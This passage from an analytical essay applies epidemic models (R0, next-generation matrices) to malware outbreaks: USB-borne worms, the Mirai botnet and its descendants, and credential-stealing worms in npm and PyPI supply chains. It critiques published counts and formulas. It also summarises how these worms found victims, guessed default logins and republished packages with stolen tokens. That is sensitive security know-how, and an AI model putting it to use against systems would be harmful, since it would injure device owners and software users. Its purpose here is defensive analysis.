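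Carriers make up a tenth of new infections in this example but account for 45 per cent of R0, because they stay infected much longer. If defenders cleaned carriers as quickly as targeted devices, R0 would fall from 3.1 to 1.9. That seems the most useful result, since people have little reason to check a device that works normally.

In the model, R0 falls as the share of targeted devices rises, provided that carriers stay infected for longer. A mix of operating systems would then help malware spread, whereas we would normally expect it to slow the spread. This result depends on the assumption that both kinds of device transmit equally well. Carriers probably transmit less, because malware can't send itself from a device it doesn't run on, so somebody has to forward the file or plug in the cable. If carriers transmitted at a tenth of the rate of targeted devices, R0 in the example would be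 about 1.9 even with the carriers' long infections, and a larger share of targeted devices would raise it.

### Uneven use of drives

The models above assume that a drive is equally likely to turn up at any computer. Han and colleagues instead gave each drive a local area, where people use it most, a neighbouring area, where they use it less, and a global area, where they hardly use it. Their simulation had a million computers, 1,000 of them infected at the start, and a million drives. To represent malware like Stuxnet, they set the infection rate for drives far above the rate for network scanning.

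The malware died out however often people used drives in the neighbouring area, as long as that area was less than twice as wide as the local one. When it was ten times as wide, the malware died out if people used drives there at 5 per cent of the local rate. Han and colleagues concluded that limiting the use of drives in neighbouring areas could stop an outbreak.

They also compared their model with the 2011 model and with a third model that had two areas. The 2011 model produced the most infections and the fastest spread, while theirs produced the fewest infections and the slowest spread. They considered their model the most realistic because they found its assumptions the most reasonable, but they did not compare any of the three with a real outbreak.

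The comparison also does not isolate the effect of uneven use. Their model becomes the 2011 one when people use drives everywhere at the local rate, so drives in the 2011 model make many more visits. The three areas affect the equations only through an average rate of use, which multiplies the infection rate. The malware spread less because people used drives less, and the same reduction in a uniform model would have had the same effect. If the average stays constant but some hosts have more contacts than others, R0 rises, as the formula from Rozan and colleagues shows.

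A model needs separate groups of computers to show what happens when drives stay mostly in one place. In *Modeling and Analyzing the Spread of Flash Disk Worms via Multiple Subnets*, Li, Peng and Song consider worms that spread by network and by drive between subnets, some of them physically isolated. They conclude that the most effective defence is to prevent the first infection in a subnet, because the other computers there are soon infected too.

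The wider outbreak then depends on how many new subnets each infected subnet infects. Suppose a subnet has 200 computers, all of which become infected, and each has a 1 per cent chance of passing the worm to a new subnet by drive. An infected subnet then infects two others on average. Cleaning computers faster helps only if it happens before the drives leave, and there may be little time if the whole subnet is infected within hours. Checking drives as they leave a subnet would be as effective against the overall outbreak as checking them as they enter, but only the check on entry helps the owner of one isolated plant.

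### Models without a threshold

All these models have a threshold at 1, but in some others the virus never dies out. Including removable drives in a model is not enough to cause this, because Zhu, Yang and Ren (2012) also include them in *Modeling and analysis of the spread of computer virus* and prove that the virus dies out when their threshold quantity is below 1.

The assumption responsible is that some computers are already infected when they connect to the internet. *The effect of infected external computers on the spread of viruses* presents a model with infected computers outside the network, and in it the number of infections always settles above zero. If g infected computers arrive each day and few of the others are infected yet, the equation for infected computers becomes

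dI/dt = g + βI − γI.

Infected computers arrive at a rate of g per day, so the number infected cannot stay at zero. If R0 = β/γ is below 1, the number settles at (g/γ)/(1 − R0). Suppose two infected computers arrive each day and each stays infected for five days. Without onward spread, 10 computers would be infected at any time. With an R0 of 0.5 there would be 20, and with an R0 of 0.9 there would be 100.

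These arrivals are seeds in the sense used for Stuxnet, and the formula applies the earlier one for the average chain from a seed, 1/(1 − R0), to a steady stream of seeds. R0 means the same thing as before, and lowering it still reduces the number of infections. The only difference is that the infection is no longer certain to disappear once R0 is below 1.

Malware can also "persist" in the model when a real network would rarely be infected. If one infected computer arrives every 100 days and R0 is 0.5, the formula gives an average of 0.1 infected computers. A real network can't have a tenth of an infected computer, so it would be clean most of the time, with occasional short outbreaks.

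Zhang and Li (2020) also found that the virus always persists in a model with infected removable media. A model behaves this way if infected drives keep arriving at a fixed rate, however few computers are infected. But every infected drive got the malware from some computer. If the model includes that computer, cleaning it reduces the supply of infected drives, and the model again has a threshold below which the virus dies out. Whether a threshold exists therefore depends on which computers the model includes.

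*The effect of infected external computers on the spread of viruses* concludes that eradicating viruses from the internet would be practically impossible. This is plausible for viruses as a whole, because people keep writing new ones, but less convincing for any one worm, because the owners of outside computers also clean theirs and fewer stay infected. For a single isolated plant, though, a model without a threshold is probably the better guide. The plant's owner can't clean the rest of the world's computers but can control how many infections arrive and how far each one spreads inside, and the formula includes both.

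### Recalculating a published R0

Wang and colleagues added a latent stage to the host-and-carrier model, in which a computer or drive has the worm but does not yet pass it on. They also let computers and drives enter and leave the population. They simulated the model with two sets of parameters, one meant to make the worm die out and the other to make it persist.

The published formula for R0 is the square root of the whole product of the two transmission steps, which is correct if each drive infection counts as its own generation. The matrices used to derive the formula give the same result, and a later proof uses 1 − R0², which is also consistent with a square root. However, the reported values of R0 do not follow from this formula.

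| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run number of computers without the worm | 7.5 | 75 |
| Long-run number of drives | 1 | 1 |
| Product of the two steps | 0.0078 | 2.13 |
| R0 from the published formula | 0.088 | 1.46 |
| R0 as reported | 0.0039 | 1.067 |

In the second set, one infectious computer leads to about 0.143 infectious drives, and one infectious drive leads to about 14.9 infectious computers. The product is 2.13 and its square root is 1.46. The reported R0 of 1.067 is half the product, and the value reported for the first set is also half of that set's product, although the formula contains no factor of one half. The sensitivity analysis doesn't use the square root either. In it, R0 rises by 10 per cent when either infection rate rises by 10 per cent, which is correct for the product, but the square root would rise by only about 5 per cent.

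Neither error changes the prediction of whether the worm spreads in these two examples, because both reported values fall on the correct side of 1. For other parameters, using half the product can give the wrong prediction. If the product is 1.5, R0 is about 1.22 and the worm can spread, but half the product is 0.75, which would wrongly imply that it dies out.

The population sizes are a bigger problem for realism. Both simulations start with 90,000 computers and 9,000 drives. In the second set, 0.75 new computers arrive per unit of time and 1 per cent of existing ones leave, so without the worm the population would settle at 75 computers. Drives arrive at 0.1 per unit of time and leave at 10 per cent, so their population would settle at one. In the first set, computers leave ten times as fast, and only about 600 of the 90,000 remain after 50 units of time. Because so many computers leave,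 much of the fall in infected computers there would happen even if nobody removed the worm.

The worm's persistence in the second set is just as artificial. The model has one drive in the long run, and the latent stage keeps the infectious part below a third of a drive. Differential equations allow this because they describe averages, which can be fractions. In a real office with a single drive, the outbreak could end whenever somebody cleaned or discarded that drive.

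Wang and colleagues also found fewer infections in their model than in an earlier one without latent stages, and concluded that theirs was more effective at controlling worms. But the difference comes from the models' assumptions, so it isn't evidence of better control. We would need data from an outbreak to judge which model is more accurate.

None of the numerical examples above uses parameters fitted to such data. Wang and colleagues took theirs from three earlier modelling papers. Hernández Guillén and Martín del Rey used illustrative values, as did the 2020 model of weakly and strongly protected computers. Han and colleagues came closest by choosing settings to represent malware like Stuxnet, but they left tests on real trace data for future work. Their low network rate is also hard to reconcile with the view of Byres and colleagues that Stuxnet moved quickly within a site because it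 had several network routes. Researchers have fitted epidemic models to the traffic of worms that scan the internet, but carrying a drive between computers creates no network traffic to measure.

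## Mirai: one worm across cameras, recorders and routers

Mirai's operators used the cameras, video recorders and home routers it infected to knock websites and internet companies offline by flooding them with traffic. The worm appeared on 1 August 2016. After its source code became public at the end of September, rival groups ran their own versions. Mirai scanned the internet at random, so researchers could follow much of its spread from outside, unlike that of Stuxnet, which spread out of sight on USB drives. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) is the main account and covers August 2016 to February 2017.

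### How Mirai infected a new device

An infected device sends probes to random internet addresses. If another device answers, the infected one tries ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a built-in list of 62 factory defaults. When a login works, it reports the address and the login to the operators' server. A separate program, the loader, then logs in and installs Mirai, and the new device starts scanning too. In most earlier botnets (networks of infected devices under an operator's control), infected devices attacked new ones directly. *Hey, you, keep away from my device* (2017) identifies the use of a central server for this step as what is special about Mirai.

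A model of host-to-host spread can still describe Mirai if it attributes each infection to the device that found the victim. Each entry of K is then the number of devices that one infected device finds and the loader then infects.

This works only while the loader keeps up. If a loader can install 500 copies an hour, the outbreak adds at most 500 devices an hour, however many are scanning, and growth becomes linear instead of exponential. If the loader stops, every entry in K drops to zero, although the infected devices keep scanning and reporting.

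Operators can also delay the loader, which runs independently of the scanning. According to slides for a 2018 talk by Antonakakis and colleagues, this allows operators to build up a "hit list" of weak devices first. When they then infect the whole list at once, we can infer little from the burst about how fast infected devices find new ones.

Mirai grew more slowly than Code-Red. Antonakakis and colleagues list the devices' low bandwidth, the need to guess logins and a loader bottleneck among the possible reasons. Their counts make a simple bottleneck unlikely, because a loader working at its limit would have infected devices at a steady rate. Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in the first ten minutes, or 1,100 a minute, but over the rest of the first day the total rose by only about 45 a minute. Some new infections replaced devices that had dropped out, but these would have brought the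 loader's rate back to 1,100 a minute by the end of the day only if devices stayed infected for about an hour on average.

### A matrix for random scanning

Suppose that an infected device of class j sends sⱼ probes a day and stays infectious for Tⱼ days. Each probe goes to one of Ω addresses at random. Class i has Nᵢ vulnerable devices, and a probe that reaches one of them leads to an infection with probability qᵢ. The entry in row i and column j of the next-generation matrix is then

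Kᵢⱼ = sⱼTⱼ × qᵢNᵢ/Ω.

The part before the multiplication sign depends only on the class that sends the probes, and the part after it only on the class that receives them. Infected devices of different classes may cause different numbers of infections, but they all draw their victims from the same pool, in the same proportions. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | One infected camera | One infected router |
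|---|---|---|
| New infections in cameras | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| New infections in routers | 1.2 | 0.7 |

A camera causes 3 infections and a router 1.75, and in both cases 60 per cent of the new infections are in cameras. The mix therefore settles at 60 per cent cameras after a single generation, and the average number of infections per device is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1.8 + 0.7 = 2.5. These are the two diagonal entries. With random scanning, R0 is always the sum of the diagonal, to which each class contributes its own entry:

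R0 = Σ sᵢTᵢqᵢNᵢ/Ω.

This shortcut fails for most other matrices. In the first two-class example, R0 was 1.1 although the diagonal entries added up to 0.9, because infections crossed between the classes more often than they would with a shared pool.

Protecting every camera leaves only the routers' 0.7, so the outbreak dies out, whereas protecting every router leaves R0 at 1.8. Protecting five sixths of the cameras is enough to bring R0 down to 1, because it cuts their contribution from 1.8 to 0.3. If probes succeed equally often against both classes, cameras make up 60 per cent of the vulnerable devices, so five sixths of the cameras is half of all vulnerable devices. Defenders who protected cameras and routers at the same rate would have to reach 60 per cent of them for the same result.

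Random scanning also makes R0 easier to measure. With ten classes, a general matrix has 100 entries to estimate, but with random scanning only ten contributions to R0 need to be estimated, one per class.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *IoT Security*, assigned values to most of these factors in a model with a single class. They assumed 110,000 vulnerable devices, 3.4 billion addresses and 27 probes a second, and calculated a chance of about 15 per cent that ten guesses from the list of 62 include the right one. With these values, each infected device infects about 11 others a day at the start of the outbreak, and the number of infected devices doubles every 89 minutes. If every login had worked, it would have doubled every 13 minutes.

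Ling and colleagues report that their curve agrees with the 2017 study's data at the critical points. But they took their figure of 110,000 vulnerable devices from those same data, and Mirai had infected about twice as many devices or more by September. Their scan rate may also be too high. They equate 27 probes a second with about 2,000 bytes a second, whereas Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that most infected devices scanned at below 250 bytes a second. The mean could still be much higher if some devices were fast, and the 2017 estimate is a lower bound, since devices may have paused their scanning to try logins. Early growth depends only on the product of the scan rate and the number of vulnerable devices, so a scan rate that is too high could offset a device count that is too low. Ten probes a second and 300,000 vulnerable devices would give almost the same doubling time.

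The equation has no removal term either, and neither does the one in *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016), which proposes slowing worms' scanning to give administrators time to respond. Without removal, slower scanning only delays the outbreak, and halving the scan rate doubles the time the worm needs to reach any given share of hosts. When the model includes removal, slower scanning can end the outbreak, because the scan rate is a factor in every entry of K. Cutting it by more than 60 per cent would bring R0 in the camera and router example from 2.5 to below 1.

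### Counting infected devices

Antonakakis and colleagues counted infections with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so much of the traffic they receive comes from scanning. A device that sends 27 probes a second to random addresses would hit the telescope about once every 27 seconds. Mirai's probes also share a feature that other packets would match by chance only about once in four billion.

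Over seven months the telescope received 116 billion such probes from 55.4 million addresses. The addresses far outnumber the infected devices, because internet providers often give a device a new address. The researchers therefore counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

| Date | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2016, first minute | 834 |
| First 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | 64,500 |
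| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 |
| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

To find out what the devices were, the researchers used data from Censys, a company that regularly scans the internet and records how devices identify themselves. They kept only records made within 20 minutes of Mirai activity at the same address, which left 1.8 million records from 1.2 million addresses. In 31.5 per cent of these they could identify the device's type, maker or model. The mix of device types depended heavily on which service on the device had answered:

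| Service | Share of all records | Routers | Cameras and recorders | Type unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router management (CWMP) | 28.3% | 4.7% | none listed | 95.3% |
| Remote login (Telnet) | 26.4% | 17.4% | 9.4% | 73.1% |
| Secure web pages (HTTPS) | 19.1% | 6.3% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| File transfer (FTP) | 17.8% | 49.5% | 0.4% | 49.0% |
| Encrypted login (SSH) | 8.3% | 4.0% | none listed | 95.6% |

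Among devices of known type, the outbreak seems to be mainly in cameras according to the web-page records, but almost entirely in routers according to the file-transfer records. The results differ because different kinds of device offer different services. Mirai also shut down some services on the devices it infected, so later scans could not reach those services. The researchers warned against adding up the rows, because one device can appear in several. Within the Telnet records alone, the share of cameras and recorders could be anywhere from 9.4 to 82.5 per cent, depending on what the unidentified devices were.

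We therefore can't divide Mirai's R0 into a contribution from cameras and one from routers. Even a complete list of infected devices would not be enough. One kind of device can be common on the list because many of them are vulnerable or because they stay infected for a long time, and their contribution to R0 also depends on how fast they scan.

### The 75-minute doubling time

Antonakakis and colleagues report that the number of devices infected with Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes, though one of their captions gives 76. Bursztein, a co-author, writes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that it doubled at this pace "in those early hours".

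The published counts do not fit steady doubling every 75 minutes. Going from one device to 11,000 takes 13.4 doublings, which would have lasted almost 17 hours at that rate, but the count reached 11,000 in the first ten minutes. It then took 19 hours and 50 minutes to grow from 11,000 to 64,500. That is about 2.6 doublings, at about 7.8 hours each.

The researchers most likely calculated the 75-minute doubling time by averaging over the whole first day, starting from the single machine that began the scanning. The 2018 slides date the start of the expansion to 03:59 and give 64,500 infected devices at 23:59, 20 hours later. Growth from one device to 64,500 takes almost 16 doublings, or one about every 75 minutes. (The 2017 paper puts the start at 04:37, which would give 73.) If so, the figure combines a ten-minute burst with much slower growth over the rest of the day, and Mirai may never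 have doubled every 75 minutes for long.

The operators seem to have caused the burst. A single server had scanned the internet from 01:42 to 03:59, which could have given the loader a list of targets. If there were 300,000 vulnerable devices and 15 per cent of attempts succeeded, finding 11,000 devices in that time would have taken about 100,000 probes a second, which is possible for a server with a fast connection but not for a camera. The operators may also have controlled some of the devices already. In either case, most of the first 11,000 infections were seeds and don't belong in K. In the equation used by Ling and colleagues, growth from one infected device to 11,000 takes about 20 hours.

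The 7.8-hour figure is therefore probably closer to the pace at which infected devices found new ones. It is also only an average, and growth may have been faster in the morning than in the evening.

### From growth rate to R0

Even an accurate growth rate would not be enough to determine R0. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected devices grows at the rate r = β − γ, the transmission rate minus the removal rate. A researcher who counts infected devices sees only this difference, but R0 is the ratio β/γ. If devices stay infectious for T days on average, γ is 1/T, and

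R0 = βT = (r + 1/T)T = 1 + rT.

A doubling time of 75 minutes means that r is about 13.3 per day. R0 then depends almost entirely on T:

| Average time infectious | R0 if infections double every 75 minutes | R0 if infections double every 7.8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| One day | 14 | 3.1 |
| One week | 94 | 16 |

With an R0 of 3.1, defenders could stop the outbreak by protecting just over two thirds of the vulnerable devices, but with an R0 of 94 they would have to protect about 99 per cent.

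The formula also assumes that all classes stay infectious for the same time. If they don't, each class's contribution counts for less the longer its devices stay infectious, because many of the infections they cause come too late to affect early growth. For cameras that contribute C to R0 and routers that contribute D, the growth rate satisfies

1 = C/(1 + rT₁) + D/(1 + rT₂),

where T₁ is the infectious time of cameras and T₂ that of routers. In the example with contributions of 1.8 and 0.7, r is 1.5 per day if both classes stay infectious for one day. Suppose that routers instead stay infectious for four days. An outbreak with the same growth rate and the same contribution from cameras must then have a router contribution of 1.96, and its R0 is about 3.8 instead of 2.5. Nobody could tell the two outbreaks apart from their early growth.

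A slow loader has a similar effect. If devices wait an hour on average between discovery and infection, with a constant chance of being infected at any moment during the wait, R0 is higher by a factor of 1 + r/24. With a doubling time of 75 minutes and one day of infectiousness, R0 rises from 14 to about 22. Waiting devices don't scan yet, so each infected device must cause more infections to produce the same growth rate.

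Evidence also suggests that Mirai later became unable to sustain itself. In *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, Griffioen concludes that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not constantly started new infections. The data, described in Griffioen's thesis *Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022), come from January to March 2018 and include 300 million login attempts on 7,500 honeypots, which are decoys that imitate vulnerable devices. Of the addresses that scanned or tried to log in, 87 per cent sent packets built in Mirai's distinctive way.

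This finding is compatible with an R0 well above 1 in 2016, since R0 describes spread through a population in which no device is yet infected or protected. By 2018 several versions of Mirai were competing for the same devices and shutting each other out, and some owners had protected theirs. If a version has an R0 of 3 but its rivals already hold 70 per cent of the vulnerable devices, each infected device infects only 0.9 others on average. Each seed still leads to an average of ten infections, including itself, so an operator can maintain a large botnet by continually planting new seeds. We can't rule out that operators also did much of the seeding in 2016, particularly given the first ten minutes.

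### The router wave of November 2016

On 26 November 2016, probes with Mirai's fingerprint began targeting a service that internet providers use to manage their customers' routers. A new version of the worm exploited a flaw in that service, so it could infect routers without guessing a password. In the model, this adds a new host class, with its own row and column in the matrix.

A new class of device can give an operator a reason to abandon the old ones, because an infected device with a fixed number of probes has to divide them between the classes. Suppose the old targets contribute 2.5 to R0 when devices search only for them, and the new routers contribute 4 when devices search only for those. If devices split their probes equally, R0 is 1.25 + 2 = 3.25, which is less than the 4 that the operator would get by searching for routers alone. If every infected device could search for both at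 full speed, the contributions would add up to 6.5.

The number of infected devices peaked at about 600,000 within days. If the older infections stayed at 200,000 to 300,000, Mirai added roughly 300,000 to 400,000 routers. Between 25 and 27 November, seven of the ten most infected networks fell in the ranking as European networks, including Eircom and TalkTalk, moved up. By 10 December the European networks had dropped back, and Mirai was again concentrated in South America and South-East Asia.

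Antonakakis and colleagues think patching best explains the decline, because the German provider Deutsche Telekom patched its routers soon after the attack. They suggest infections lingered because the routers may have had to restart before the patch took effect. In the model, the patch reduces the chance of infecting such a router to zero, which sets the routers' row to zero and leaves the other classes unchanged. The return to the earlier geographic distribution fits this well. The later fall to about 100,000 needs another explanation, since the largest losses were in Colombian and Vietnamese networks. The most likely explanation is clean-up by providers.

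The best-known figure from this wave, 900,000 Deutsche Telekom routers, is probably mostly a count of failed infection attempts. Bursztein writes that attackers compromised the routers, but also that the faulty new version knocked them offline while trying to infect them. The telescope count peaked at about 600,000 devices worldwide, so 900,000 German routers can't all have been infected and scanning at the same time. The man behind the attack told a German court that he never meant the routers to stop working, because he wanted to use them in his botnet. A router that crashes infects nothing, so an epidemic model should not count it as infectious.

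### Mirai's descendants in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent botnets still descend from Mirai. Aisuru appeared in 2024 and spread among routers, video recorders and similar devices. According to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, its operators moved on to Android TV boxes around August 2025, using a separate code base. The TV-box botnet became known as Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that somebody used Aisuru to seed Kimwolf in October 2025.

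Kimwolf does not fit the random-scanning matrix. A home router normally shields the devices behind it from random probes, so Mirai's scans could not normally reach a TV box on a home network. Kimwolf reached such devices through residential proxy networks, which relay their customers' traffic through other people's home connections. The proxies gave it access to a class of device that random scanning can't reach, much as USB drives did for Stuxnet. Mirai peaked at 600,000 devices. SecurityWeek puts Kimwolf at roughly 2 million, and Akamai, an internet company that helped disrupt the botnets, estimates 1 to 4 million for Aisuru and Kimwolf together.

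The security firm Synthient published the weakness behind this route on 2 January 2026. That slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but KrebsOnSecurity reports that several other botnets have copied the method and now compete for the same devices. On 19 March, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany disrupted the servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. KrebsOnSecurity reports that Canadian police arrested a man in Ottawa in May on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

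The operation disrupted the servers only briefly. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* finds that only 9 per cent of Aisuru's known control servers stayed active afterwards, but that within four months there were more than twice as many known servers as before the operation. This count relies on a public database of volunteers' reports, so some of the increase may come from more reporting. The equipment maker Nokia, which took part in the operation, reports that Kimwolf broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. By its count, the number of devices taking part in attacks on a given day rose over the same period from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million.

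Losing its servers can halt a botnet's growth for a time, but it doesn't change how many devices are vulnerable. Any operator with a working server can start infecting them again, which was not true of the German routers after they were patched. The current number of vulnerable devices is hard to estimate. Censys counts the Android devices on the open internet that expose the service Kimwolf targets. That count fell by just over 500 after the operation and has since returned to nearly its level of a year earlier. The drop is tiny compared with a botnet of about 2 million devices, and scans of the open internet can't detect TV boxes behind home routers.

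## Stolen credentials as a bridge between servers, accounts and software packages

Mirai spread by guessing factory passwords, and most guesses failed. Other worms search each machine they infect for credentials that its owner uses elsewhere. A stolen credential normally works until somebody revokes it, and it often gives access to a different kind of system from the one that held it. A key on a server can give a worm access to a cloud account, and a token on a programmer's laptop can let it modify a software package that thousands of other machines install.

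Five host classes matter in these outbreaks. Exposed servers are misconfigured and accept commands from anyone on the internet. Customers use cloud accounts to rent computers and storage from companies like Amazon, and anyone who has an account's key can control what is rented through it. Programmers write software on developer machines, and build systems automatically turn their code into finished releases. Published packages are shared code in public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

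A published package is a carrier, like a USB drive. It still needs its own class in the matrix because the registry removes altered packages, but owners have to clean infected machines themselves.

### Why one key can expose many machines

A device infected with Mirai had to find its victims one by one, but a stolen cloud key can give access to many machines at once, because cloud companies give customers tools for managing all their machines together. In May 2026, attackers published altered versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package for Python. SafeDep, a company that searches registries for malicious packages, found that the altered versions stole cloud credentials and then spread to other machines through these tools. If an account controls 200 machines, one stolen key can lead to 200 infections, even if none of those machines has a flaw or accepts connections from the internet.

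A publishing token can likewise cover every package its owner maintains, and several people often have access to the same packages. TanStack, which makes tools for building websites, had seven maintainers on its npm account. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), this gave thieves seven separate targets for the same packages.

The averages in K don't show how unevenly useful keys are distributed among machines. Suppose 99 in 100 infected machines hold no useful key, and the hundredth holds a key to 200 machines. The average is 2 new infections per machine, the same as if every machine infected exactly two others. But if an attacker starts by infecting ten machines, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of them holds a useful key and the outbreak ends.

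### TeamTNT and the stolen Amazon keys

Cado Security's *Team TNT* describes a worm from August 2020 that the company considered the first to steal Amazon cloud keys. The worm searched the internet for servers running Docker, a program that runs other software in sealed units called containers. If the owner had left Docker open to outside commands, the worm installed itself in a new container. It then used the server to mine the cryptocurrency Monero and sent any Amazon keys stored there to its operators, who called themselves TeamTNT.

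One mining service's public statistics listed 119 compromised systems, including build servers and members of server clusters. This is a minimum, because TeamTNT also ran other campaigns. The two Monero wallets Cado linked to these attacks had earned about $300.

Cado also sent TeamTNT's server planted Amazon keys that would raise an alarm if anyone used them. It had not seen any of them used by the time it published. Its researchers concluded that TeamTNT either checked stolen keys by hand or had automation that did not work. However, the test was short, and a few unused keys can't rule out that the group used others. Even if Cado had planted ten keys and seen none used, TeamTNT could still have been using a quarter of the keys it stole.

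The evidence therefore shows the worm spreading from server to server and sending keys out, but it doesn't show an infection crossing into a cloud account. We can count a theft in K if the worm uses the stolen key to log in and install another copy of itself, because it would then keep spreading even if its operators disappeared. If it only sends the key to its operators, any infection they start with it later is a new introduction.

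### A case where attackers used the keys

Datadog Security Labs' *An analysis of a TeamTNT doppelgänger* (2024) covers a similar campaign against open Docker servers. The researchers took their counts from victim lists that the operators had accidentally left on the open internet. By early February 2024, about two and a half weeks after the campaign began installing malware, more than 560 machines were mining cryptocurrency and more than 400 had a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to return. The operators had also collected about 30 cloud keys from 16 accounts. Nineteen of the keys were long-lived and probably still worked.

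Datadog confirmed that these operators used stolen keys to enter the cloud environment of at least one victim, where they tried to create an administrator account.

We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how often the attackers crossed from machines to cloud accounts, which is rarely possible for malware. The two lists of machines may overlap, so the total was between about 560 and 960. If the keys came from those machines, the attackers obtained access to one cloud account for every 35 to 60 machines, but only one account was confirmed to have been used. That count is a minimum, since Datadog could not see every use, and its reports to the cloud companies presumably cut some attacks short.

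Neither number is an entry in K. A person seems to have done the crossing by hand. Datadog saw only 16 internet addresses scanning for new victims, far fewer than the number of infected machines, so the operators may have infected most of the servers directly.

### The loop through a package registry

A package worm can automatically use the credentials it steals to spread, a step TeamTNT apparently left to its operators. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) describes how the Shai-Hulud worm did this on npm, which GitHub runs. When a developer or build system installs an altered package, code in the package runs during installation and searches the machine for tokens. If it finds one that allows publishing, the worm adds itself to packages the token covers and releases them as new versions under their usual names. Those versions then infect the machines that install them.

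If we put developer machines and build systems in one class for simplicity, the matrix has the same form as the one for computers and USB drives:

| | One infected machine | One altered package |
|---|---|---|
| New infections in machines | 0 | m |
| New infections in packages | t × k | 0 |

Here m is the number of machines that an altered package infects before the registry removes it, t is the share of infected machines with a usable publishing token, and k is the number of packages that such a token gives access to. As with drives, R0 is the square root of m × t × k.

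Suppose that an altered package infects 50 machines, one machine in 100 has a token, and each token gives access to ten packages. The product is 50 × 0.01 × 10 = 5, and R0 is its square root, about 2.2, so the worm can spread.

But this assumes that the ten packages infect 500 different machines, and packages from one publisher often share users. If everyone who installs one of the ten installs them all, the ten packages infect only 50 machines. On average, 0.5 of these hold a token for another publisher's packages, and the worm dies out. An outbreak with the same m, t and k can therefore be above or below the threshold, depending on how much the packages' users overlap.

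A modeler can avoid part of this problem by treating a publisher, with all the packages that one token gives access to, as a single host. The modeler then needs to know how many different machines a publisher's packages infect, and how many new publishers each machine exposes. Counting different machines matters for a publisher like TanStack, whose packages include a router for web applications and add-ons that people install alongside it, because one machine can have several of them.

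If the worm publishes altered packages within minutes of finding a token, revoking the token the next day is too late to prevent those releases, but it can still stop the worm or its operators from using the token again. Removing the altered packages sooner lowers m, which directly slows the automatic loop.

### From Shai-Hulud to TeamPCP

The first wave of Shai-Hulud began in September 2025 with compromised maintainers' accounts. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued an alert, *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), which told developers to use phishing-resistant logins. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*, a news summary, reports 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. It also quotes GitHub's view that the worm could have caused "an endless stream of attacks" without quick action. GitHub is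 in effect claiming that R0 was above 1 before defenders responded. That may well be right, but the number of altered packages can't confirm it, because attackers can also publish packages themselves.

Shai-Hulud 2.0 followed in November. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Datadog counted 796 altered packages. Together these packages normally had more than 20 million downloads a week, a measure of their popularity rather than of the number of infected machines. The worm copied itself without a central command server that defenders could shut down to stop it, whereas Mirai depended on its loader.

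The second wave also published stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories. GitHub warned that attackers can keep stolen tokens and start a new campaign weeks or months later. A token stolen in one wave can therefore start the next, and the two waves then look like one long outbreak even if the worm died out in between.

The main campaigns of 2026 came from a group called TeamPCP. According to the security company Wiz (2026), its targets included the security scanner Trivy, the password manager Bitwarden and software from the business-software company SAP. The Trivy attack led to the theft of more than 90 gigabytes of data from the European Commission's web hub, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI* (2026). On 29 April the group began a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, according to research by the company Socket cited in heise online's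 *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026). The campaign's largest wave began on 11 May.

### How many packages on 11 May?

Hackread reported more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) gives 404 versions, and *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026) gives 403 versions of 172 packages over 48 hours. NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026) cites 373 versions of 169 packages.

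Most of the differences between the counts can be explained. The count of 373 dates from 12 May, when the companies tracking the wave were still adding to their lists. Wiz later published a list of 413 versions of 178 packages. Seven of those versions, from six packages, appear to come from TeamPCP's earlier attacks on SAP, Intercom and Lightning. Without them, the list has 406 versions of 172 packages.

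The two periods are also compatible. TanStack's first altered package appeared at 19:20 UTC on 11 May. The last version listed in Averlon's *GHSA-27f5-xjrr-q9ff* (2026), a copy of the security notice for the search software OpenSearch, appeared at 00:47 the next day, so the releases spanned about five and a half hours and two calendar dates.

Some higher figures probably come from counting versions as packages. *Mistral AI SDK, TanStack Router hit in npm software supply chain attack* (2026) gives a total of 170 packages, but its numbers for five of the affected groups add up to 243. The article lists 18 packages for one of these groups, @beproduct, while Wiz lists one package with 18 altered versions. Frazier (2026) counts at least 235 packages in *Responding to the Latest Mini-Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack*, possibly for a similar reason or because the count includes packages from other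 attacks.

An epidemic model should count infected packages rather than altered versions. A second altered version of a package isn't a new infection if the first is still available, though it gives the malware another chance to reach users, for example if the first version did not work. Counting versions would overstate the number of infected packages by a factor of about 2.4.

Counting packages can also mislead, because one token or release system can give access to a whole group of them. Judging by their names, the 172 packages belong to only about 25 projects, some of which may share an owner. TanStack and UiPath, a company that sells automation software, account for 108 of the packages.

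### Secondary infections and the attackers' own releases

The attackers compromised TanStack themselves, by planting malware in the project's release system without stealing an npm token. When maintainers accepted two ordinary code changes, the release system ran the malware. The malware obtained short-lived permission to publish and released two altered versions of each of 42 packages, about six minutes apart. In the model, the attackers seeded one build system, which then infected 42 packages.

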